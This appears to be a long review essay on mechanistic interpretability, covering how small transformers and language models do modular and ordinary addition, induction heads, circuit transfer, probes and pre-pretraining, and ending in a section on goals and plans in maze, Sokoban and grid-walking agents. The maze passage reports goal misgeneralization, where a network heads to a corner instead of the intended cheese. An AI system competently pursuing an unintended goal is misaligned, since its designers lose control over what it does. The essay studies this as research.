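In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Each prompt was two numbers and an equals sign. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorized them. After about 10,000 passes through this data, it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

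The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights, now called the Clock, turns numbers into angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is an angle of w = 30°, so 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. The model represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. Two identities then produce the cosine and sine of the sum:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = 0·(−0.87) − (−1)·0.5  = 0.5
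sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb) = (−1)·(−0.87) + 0·0.5 = 0.87
```

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. The model still has to turn this position into an answer, so it gives every candidate c a score:

*score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)*

The score reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 2. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87, so a little noise could cause a mistake. On a second circle, where each hour is 150°, 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. If the model adds the two scores, the total is 2 for the answer 2 and 1 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, 0 and 4, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The 113-hour model combines five circles, each with its own frequency. With any one of them alone, a wrong answer would score 0.998.

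Nanda and colleagues found that five such waves explained 95% of the variation in the model's scores. The model uses these waves, since removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else improved them.

The model changed gradually before its accuracy on new pairs suddenly improved. Nanda and colleagues repeatedly measured its performance during training, both with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. They found that the model memorized answers for the first 1,400 passes, then developed the Clock over the next 8,000. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the model lost its memorized answers. Weight decay probably drives this process, because the Clock needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the models never generalized.

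### Clock or Pizza

The Clock has to multiply a value that depends on one number by a value that depends on the other. Attention can do this because its weights can depend on one number while the content it copies depends on the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them so that attention could only average the two vectors. These models also learned to add, using an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza.

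The Pizza starts with the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. If A and B are their angles, the midpoint is:

*cos((A − B)/2) · (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))*

For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies halfway between the centre and 7 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock, so the model only has to recognize the line. Its score is the Clock's score times an extra factor:

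*score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))*

The factor is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and it falls to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 9 and 3 and 10 and 4 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums, which are 0 and 2. Using several circles solves this problem because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a model's circles, its accuracy was 33%, compared with 91% when they kept three.

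On single circles of a model with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in output scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. A formula can therefore explain much of a model's output even when another explains nearly all of it. With ordinary attention, the scores barely showed the dependence on distance that the Pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues report sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied attention strength and network width. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither algorithm.

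Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group as a whole. With both fixed and ordinary attention, the inputs formed a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do, even in the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks and conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally.

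This is good evidence that both types of network begin by adding the two vectors, but it does not fully explain why the output scores depended so much less on distance with ordinary attention. The architecture also matters in their own results, since a network that receives the two vectors side by side forms a torus, the surface of a ring, instead of a disc. They regard the disc as a flattened torus and place both in one family of solutions. Whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how much detail a description should include.

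The choice of analysis can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that small transformers do modular multiplication by using a Clock on relabelled numbers. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6). To multiply 2 by 6, a model can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. The transformers seem to need every frequency when the numbers are in their usual order, but only a few when the numbers are arranged by exponent.

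### Symbols without a fixed meaning

The Clock and the Pizza both require every number to have a fixed place on a circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *In-Context Algebra* by reassigning the meanings of the symbols in each sequence. Their four-layer transformer receives up to 200 facts such as *pq = r*, where the letters stand for elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members. The hours of a clock under addition form a group, as do the rotations and reflections of a polygon. The letter *p* may be an hour in one sequence and a reflection in the next.

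The model still completed new facts almost perfectly, even when neither the fact nor its reverse had appeared before. Todd and colleagues did not find circles. They found rules that work on the symbols themselves:

- **Copying.** To complete *pq =*, one attention head looks for an earlier *pq = r* and copies *r*. If there is none, it uses *qp = r*, which is not always valid in groups of rotations and reflections.
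- **Identity.** Adding 0 changes nothing, and every group has an element like this. When the query contains it, one head raises the scores of both letters and another lowers the score of the identity, leaving the right answer.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose the facts are *pp = q*, *qq = p* and *rp = p*, and the query is *pq =*. The candidates are *p*, *q* and *r*. Since *pp* is already *q*, *pq* must be something else, and *qq = p* rules out *p* in the same way. Only *r* is left.

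Interventions support all three. Patching the copying head from a sequence with a repeated fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. For cancellation, Todd and colleagues found separate directions for the candidates and for the answers ruled out. Patching the candidates from one prompt into another made the model give the predicted answer 99.8% of the time.

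The account doesn't fully explain the model's accuracy on problems where copying is impossible. Identity and cancellation could solve about 68% of these problems, and associativity, which chains several facts together, could solve another 17%. The total of 85% is close to the model's accuracy of 87%, but the model scored only about 60% on problems designed to test associativity. If that rate applies here, the three methods account for about 78%, which leaves about nine percentage points unexplained.

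The model in *Assign and Add* (2026) is also given variables, but the prompt assigns each one an ordinary number. The model looks up that number and passes it to the circuit it uses for plain modular addition, where Fourier features (waves like those of the Clock) appear. Numbers with a fixed meaning thus seem to favour a geometric solution, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

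An experimenter's choice of how to split numbers into tokens can influence which mechanism a model learns for addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition from scratch developed circular representations when numbers were split into several tokens, because each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000. With one token per number, whether models developed these representations depended on the training algorithm.

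### A helix in language models

Language models mostly meet ordinary addition, which does not wrap round. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted the activations for each number a with a line and four circles:

*helix(a) = C · [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]*

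The matrix C maps these nine values to the model's activations. A line and one circle would make a helix, like a spring. The period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 corresponds to the last digit.

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a prompt and then patched in the fitted helix for the original one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial. When GPT-J adds, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the final position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

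Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. But a helix for the sum doesn't establish which algorithm computed it, because the Pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric multiplication in the model, and they say that Nanda and colleagues could not either. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. The evidence is therefore stronger for the helix representation than for the Clock algorithm.

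A model could represent numbers along a line alone, but the line would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997. For sums below 100, adding along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

The four periods also help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. If all four counted equally, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by one would score 1.12 and an answer off by ten would score 3.81. Answers ten apart match on the periods of 2, 5 and 10, so only the period of 100 separates them. Nearly three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten. Answers that were ten too low were no more common when the sum required a carry, which is evidence against another natural explanation, that the model forgets to carry.

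### Many narrow neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded from studying individual neurons that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They tested all four operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with operands and results up to 1,000 in the smaller Llama. Like the researchers who studied Othello neurons, they describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics".

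When the model computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule, counting a match when the overlap between the rule and the neuron's activity passed a threshold.

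When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. This is evidence that the model uses the rules, though the researchers based the categories on patterns they could recognize. The problems that Llama got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly, so the errors did not seem to come from having too few heuristics.

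In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They found that one path estimates the size of the answer while a parallel path computes the last digit exactly. A published review of their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a feature that responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The feature resembles an entry in a memorized addition table.

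### Adding months in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the helix to individual neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could answer by moving six places round it, like the Clock.

Feucht and colleagues patched activations between calendar questions and plain sums. An activation from *6 + 8 =* made the model answer a question about months with *February*, and an activation from a calendar question about August made it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both lead to March. The circle of months is easy to decode from the position of the word *August*, but no comparable circle appears at the final position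 until several layers after the addition, so finding a circle was not enough to show how the model calculates.

Most of the addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum modulo its own period. Goodfire, the company behind much of this research, works through 6 + 8 in *a geometric calculator*. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the longer periods narrow the choice to 14.

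### How far the accounts agree

| Study | Model | Problems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer | sums modulo 113 | five waves explain 95% of variation in scores |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | mainly GPT-J | sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | fitted helix has 86% of the real activation's effect |
| Nikankin and colleagues | mainly Llama3-8B | four operations, up to 1,000 | 91% of important neurons fit simple rules |
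| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | sums of numbers from 1 to 100, calendar and clock times | removing 28 neurons cuts accuracy from 95% to 24% |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot show which account is best. The accounts also overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds when a sum leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5 is a heuristic, but its activity also rises and falls with a period of 5. Several neurons with the same period but different peaks can together represent a position on a circle, and Feucht and colleagues observed such neurons in Llama jointly representing the correct position. Claude's two paths also fit this picture if the exact path corresponds to the period of 10 and the approximate path to the longer periods and the line, but nobody has tested this.

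The remaining disagreement is about how systematic the calculation is. Llama's addition looks more orderly than a set of unrelated tricks, but less exact than the equations of the Clock. A rotation works for every pair of numbers, while a table can be wrong about 6 and 9 and still be right about 6 and 8. There are 55 unordered pairs of final digits, so Llama's 28 neurons cannot include one for each pair. But Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for GPT-J's neurons recovered only about 75% of the performance that the real neurons gave, and Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that did not respond to every problem their rule covers.

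Different arithmetic operations don't necessarily share a mechanism either. In the smaller Llama, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than ordinary principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

Only part of the Clock carries over to language models. Interventions show that small models and language models both use periodic representations, and that Llama computes separate sums for separate periods. But the small model's frequencies have no connection with base ten, and its sums wrap round at 113. Llama adds first and converts later, and Feucht and colleagues found it surprisingly poor at explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24. Nobody has yet isolated the Clock's multiplication step in a language model. Llama's MLPs multiply pairs of signals, and in calendar questions many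 of the 28 neurons take one signal from each input, but in ordinary sums both signals in every one of these neurons mix the two inputs.

Longer numbers probably require further mechanisms. GPT-J and Llama store each number in these experiments as one token, but other models split numbers into digits and must combine them. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reviews work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in some models that store a three-digit number as one token. It also describes a model by Wen and colleagues in which noise pushes a carry signal across the boundary between two digits, causing errors of one in sums of ten-digit numbers. GPT-J's errors of ten, by contrast, had no clear connection with carrying.

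## Whether findings carry over to ordinary text

Whether a partial match like the Clock's counts as a success depends on what small tasks are for, and researchers disagree about this.

### The argument over small tasks

Defenders of small tasks compare them to the peas and mice that biologists study. Gregor Mendel could work out rules of heredity from peas because the plants are easy to cross and their traits are easy to isolate and count. Mice allow controlled experiments that nobody could run on people, though many treatments that work in mice fail in humans. Similarly, researchers can trace the whole computation of a small network and then test which parts of the explanation hold in a larger one. These defenders treat a result about a small model as a hypothesis about large models that still has to be tested.

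Mice and people share much of their biology by descent, which is a reason to expect similar results in both. The comparison is imperfect because a small trained model and a language model share an architecture and a training method but not their training data, and the data can determine which mechanism a model learns, as it did with two-hop facts.

Stephen Casper argues in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) that small tasks are easier not only because they are small. To explain a network, researchers have to guess what program it runs and then test the guess. A person can easily write the program for a toy task, but people use neural networks for problems where they can't. Guessing the program for those problems resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which has failed to scale to large problems. Casper therefore expects solving toy problems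 to help researchers explain real networks no more than solving toy problems in program synthesis helps them produce real software.

A commenter objected that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper agreed, but replied that toy work should eventually produce competitive engineering, and that six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend towards this. Christopher Potts, who defends the search for theories in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also urges researchers to analyze problems that matter instead of toy problems that only illustrate a method.

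The stronger AI agents that Khan and colleagues tested were usually good at guessing what a circuit computes, which may weaken the point about guessing. But those circuits came from small programs, so the result doesn't show that agents could guess what a large model computes.

### What "the same mechanism" means

A claim that a mechanism generalizes can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five "axes of correspondence" between models:

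| Axis | Question about two models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Do both contain components that do the same job? |
| Developmental | Do these components appear at the same stage of training? |
| Positional | Do they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? |
| Relational | Do they work with other components in the same way? |
| Configurational | Do they occupy the same region or form the same shape in the space of weights or activations? |

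Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and they depend on previous-token heads. Trott suggests that they generalize because they operate on tokens, the units a model works with, and because this helps predict the next token. A representation of an Othello board has no comparable use in most text.

To try out the axes, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine random seeds for each size. These heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in the larger ones. The layers in which they appeared varied much more. A claim such as "layer 3 contains a previous-token head" may therefore be true of only one training run, while a claim about timing holds for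 the whole family. This is an easy case because all the models had similar architectures and the same training text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute.

None of the five axes covers how much of a model's behaviour a mechanism explains, which is the main dispute about induction heads.

### Induction heads in large models

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model learns from its context by comparing its loss (prediction error) early and late in a text:

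*in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50*

A lower score means the model benefits more from what it has read. Early in training, the score of every model with more than one layer fell abruptly, just as its induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that these heads formed at a different time, the timing of the drop shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced learning from context.

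For large models, the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is mainly that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, and that the patterns seen in small models continue smoothly into large ones. Something else that develops at the same time could also cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads match similar words as well as identical ones, in which case they could account for more of what large models do.

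*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing a model's five strongest induction heads with removing the larger community of heads around them. The five heads mattered on their own in only some models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97% of the benefit of seeing a random block of tokens a second time, while removing the same number of heads from outside it destroyed 3%. But removing so many heads can do damage far beyond repeated tokens. In GPT-2-large, removing a community of 184 heads made the correct next token in natural text about 120 times less likely on average.

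Exact copying also can't explain how a model completes a prompt such as this:

> France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →

*Peru* has not appeared earlier in the prompt, so an induction head has nothing to copy. Researchers have found other heads whose output at the last position encodes the task, in this case naming a capital. Patching this output, called a function vector, into another prompt can make the model perform the same task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yin and Steinhardt found these heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples.

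Bakalova and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B puts the task information together. They used five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. To cut a connection between two positions, they replaced the keys and values that one reads from the other with those from a prompt of random words. They first kept only these connections:

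- from each input to its own output (*France* to *Paris*)
- from each output to the final arrow
- from the new input, *Peru*, to the final arrow

In this "parallel" circuit, each example contributes separately. The circuit kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalizing words and naming capital cities. Adding connections from earlier inputs to later inputs, or from earlier outputs to later outputs, raised the share to at least 90% on every task with ten examples. The model thus processes each example using information from earlier ones in its lower layers, then collects the results at the final position in its middle and upper layers.

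The connections to the final position carry information about the task rather than about particular words, unlike an induction head, which copies one specific word. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the examples feeding these connections with others from the same task, the model still answered correctly.

The circuits chosen for the 2B model also retained at least 90% of the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B and 27B, so this finding carries over to larger models in the same family. It may not carry over to ordinary prose, because the prompts are short lists in a fixed format and the smallest model scored at least 88% on each task.

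Induction heads therefore carry over as a component of large models, but not, on this evidence, as the explanation of most learning from context.

### Straighter paths in stories and on grids

Some experiments compare ordinary text and structured tasks in a single model. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* does this with Gemma-2-27B. The activations at successive tokens trace a path, and the researchers measured how sharply it turns:

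*curvature = angle between (x₂ − x₁) and (x₃ − x₂)*

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations for three successive tokens in one layer. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has a curvature of 0°, and one through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has a curvature of 90°. A layer straightens the path if its average curvature is lower than in the first layer. A straight path could make prediction easier, because the model would only have to extend the line.

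In 600 passages from stories, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 and weakened when the researchers shuffled the words. In walks on a 6 × 6 grid, it increased with walk length, as did the model's preference for valid neighbours. But in prompts with solved examples, it appeared only in parts with an explicit structure, such as a repeated template, and did not correlate with whether the model solved the task. The researchers conclude that language models have several strategies for using context and that only some of them straighten the path.

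The pattern holds in both stories and grid walks, but the evidence is correlational and does not show that the same mechanism produces it in both. On the grid, straightening correlates at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours, but this is calculated from averages at only five context lengths. Both quantities rise with context length, so many other quantities that do the same would also correlate strongly.

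The researchers also suggest that the model does not rely only on copying, since its predictions on a five-word test walk hardly improved when the same walk had already appeared once. This is weak evidence, because a walk of 1,024 words already crosses each edge of the grid about eight times in each direction, so one more example would make little difference to an induction head either.

### The same task in different words

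A finding may not carry over even between two versions of one task in the same model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, grammar or subject matter but not the underlying rule. In one of the tasks, entity binding, the prompt places a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must name what box D contains.

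For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on other variants. They counted a transfer as successful if the circuit was about as faithful as the one found on the new variant itself. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
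| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs of task variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Continuing a repeated sequence, the task associated with induction heads, was the only task where circuits transferred between every pair of variants, though it had just three variants.

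Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for one task, but the search for circuits could also have caused them. In Geng and colleagues' tests, EAP-IG found different circuits from run to run, and the margin of error here accounts for chance differences between test prompts but not between circuits. Also, 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. It is safer to conclude that a circuit found on one template may not describe how the model handles the task in general.

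Ordinary text mixes many tasks, and a circuit found on a mix of tasks can combine separate mechanisms without its faithfulness score showing this. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding alone scored 0.60 on that task.

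### What place names give away

Probes are also harder to judge on ordinary text, because the input can contain many small clues to the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. As a baseline, Garg tried to predict the coordinates from the spelling of the names alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences. An ending such as *-grad* narrows down the region.

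The spelling of place names explained 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The published probes explained between 63% and 77% of the remaining variation, so Llama's activations contain much more information about location than the spelling does.

For New York City, the floor was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The published probes scored 0.22 on the 7B model and 0.36 on the 70B model. Borough names and numbers in the input could account for these scores, so they are not evidence that either model has a map of the city, though either may still have one.

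Testing a probe on a different kind of text can remove some of the clues in the wording. For statements that compare two numbers, Garg could predict truth from the wording alone with at least 0.97 accuracy. The wording patterns learned from those statements were useless for judging Spanish–English translations, with an accuracy of 0.49, but the published probes still reached 0.97.

### Training on brackets before text

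Researchers can also train a model on a structured task first and then on text, to see what carries over. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) did this with k-Shuffle Dyck, a language in which every bracket must close but brackets of different types may cross, as in `( [ ) ]`. After a short phase of bracket training, a model with one billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that otherwise took 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Training on random strings first made the model worse at learning text.

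Hu and colleagues tested whether a smaller model kept using the same attention heads when it moved from brackets to text. After bracket training, they identified the half of its heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the model on text and tested it with only those heads active. It predicted text and judged grammar better than with random halves, but worse than with all its heads. The bracket heads therefore remained important, but in Trott's terms this is evidence about position and not about function, because text training may have changed what the heads do.

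*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that the benefit of training on other abstract tasks can come from very few attention heads. Transferring only the three heads with the most concentrated attention preserved the benefit, while transferring the three with the most diffuse attention was no better than transferring none. But the researchers picked these heads after fine-tuning on the later task, so they did not predict which heads would matter.

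Hu and colleagues suggest that training on brackets teaches a model hierarchical structure, which then helps with grammar. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with up to seven billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text. Bracket training raised average benchmark scores by at least 0.6 points in nine of twelve combinations of model size and text mixture. The gains did not consistently accompany better grammar. They appeared only with artificial tasks that improved long-range retrieval, such as repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Most of these results are each based on a single training run.

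The benefit is not reliable in every setting. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the experiment in English and five other European languages. According to *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026), the gain did not persist consistently across languages, model sizes and tokenizers. That paper also cites Stern and colleagues, who found that bracket training works no better than using the same computing power to train on more text.

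Fittschen and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a model keeps from earlier training. They trained models with 127 million weights on English text, part-of-speech tags or brackets, then reset everything tied to the vocabulary and trained the models on English. After ten million words, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was lower than without earlier training, by up to 45% for models that started on English, 20% for those that started on tags and 11% for those that started on brackets.

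Most of the advantage from English came from an induction circuit. The table shows how much of that advantage models with different starting points retained after 30 million words of the second phase.

| Starting point | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| All trained layers | 100% |
| Only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Only the first layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% |
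| All trained layers except the induction circuit and first layer | 6% |
| An induction circuit written by hand | 102% |

Fittschen and colleagues built the last circuit from measurements of the trained model, without copying any of its weights. The circuit contained no knowledge of English, yet it helped the model learn English as much as earlier training on English did. This is direct causal evidence that a mechanism first understood in small models is useful for ordinary text.

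The heads also kept their function. When the researchers repeated the second phase with three random seeds, the induction heads common to all three runs were exactly those from the first phase. Models without earlier training had no induction heads in common.

Bracket training produced no induction heads, and the ones that formed later were in different places in each run, so its benefit must come from something else. This is hard to reconcile with the retrieval gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues found, because repeating a list seems like a task for induction heads. But they used larger models and did not reset the vocabulary.

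The advantage of training on English first shrinks as training continues, because a model without earlier training forms its own induction heads after 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, perplexity was 33.2 for the model without earlier training, 32.9 for the one trained first on English and 32.2 for the one trained first on brackets. A short experiment would have ranked English far ahead of brackets.

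Other benefits do not show up in perplexity. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models to track a stack, a memory that removes the newest item first. If a program adds A and B, removes one item and then adds C, the stack contains A and C. After training on text and fine-tuning, these models predicted text no better but scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that combine several facts.

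The gains were concentrated in questions where each step depends on the previous answer. When Shinnick and colleagues used a queue, from which the oldest item leaves first, the models did worse on these questions than models without any earlier training. Training on a stack after text gave no average gain, so the order of training also matters. Shinnick and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, and it is unknown whether tracking a stack and answering these questions use the same attention heads.

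## Whether findings carry over to safety-relevant behaviour

AI safety researchers want to know what goal a system is pursuing, whether it is lying, and whether training has given it unintended behaviour. They have looked for goals in networks that solve mazes, and for lies with probes first developed on simple true and false statements. They have studied hidden behaviour in language models fine-tuned to have it.

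### A goal in a maze

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right part of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the top-right corner anyway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the network competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal inside a maze-solving network, which is a convolutional network (a type designed for images) and not a transformer. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 values, each laid out like the maze. In eleven of these grids, high values mark the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these eleven grids with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at a fork changed in 40%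 of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

They could also raise just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, which often sent the network to the matching part of the maze instead of the cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all eleven grids, so other parts of the network probably also track the cheese's location.

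The eleven grids represent the intended goal. Mini and colleagues did not find a representation of the unintended goal, the pull towards the corner, and there may be none. The corner never moves, so a fixed tendency to go up and to the right could produce the same behaviour. Their predictions of which goal the network would follow, based on three distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner, were correct in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

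### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of its rules. They count a network as planning if it forms sequences of future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these sequences influence what it does.

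For each square, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to read the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another to read the direction in which a box would next leave it. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. Probes on the raw board did far worse, so the network had computed most of this information itself. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network extra time to compute.

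To test whether the routes affect the player's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then solved 90% to 99% of levels by the long route, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar length. With boxes, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

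Researchers can therefore decode and edit the routes. The evidence that the network evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a decoded route runs into an obstacle and then changes.

### Maps, values and rhymes in language models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal one move at a time. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 76% of the cells correctly and a linear probe 39%. The decoded maps showed roughly where the player and the goal were, but not exactly where the walls were.

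Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many mistakes come from a blurred map rather than the lack of a goal. But the real grid accounted for more of the model's moves overall (87%) than the decoded map (83%), so some of the blur probably comes from the probe.

They could also decode short plans. After the model had written out its reasoning, a decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first six moves correctly 5% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.02% of the time, though guessing straight lines would do better.

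The interventions were much less successful than in Sokoban. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it provides little evidence of an internal map.

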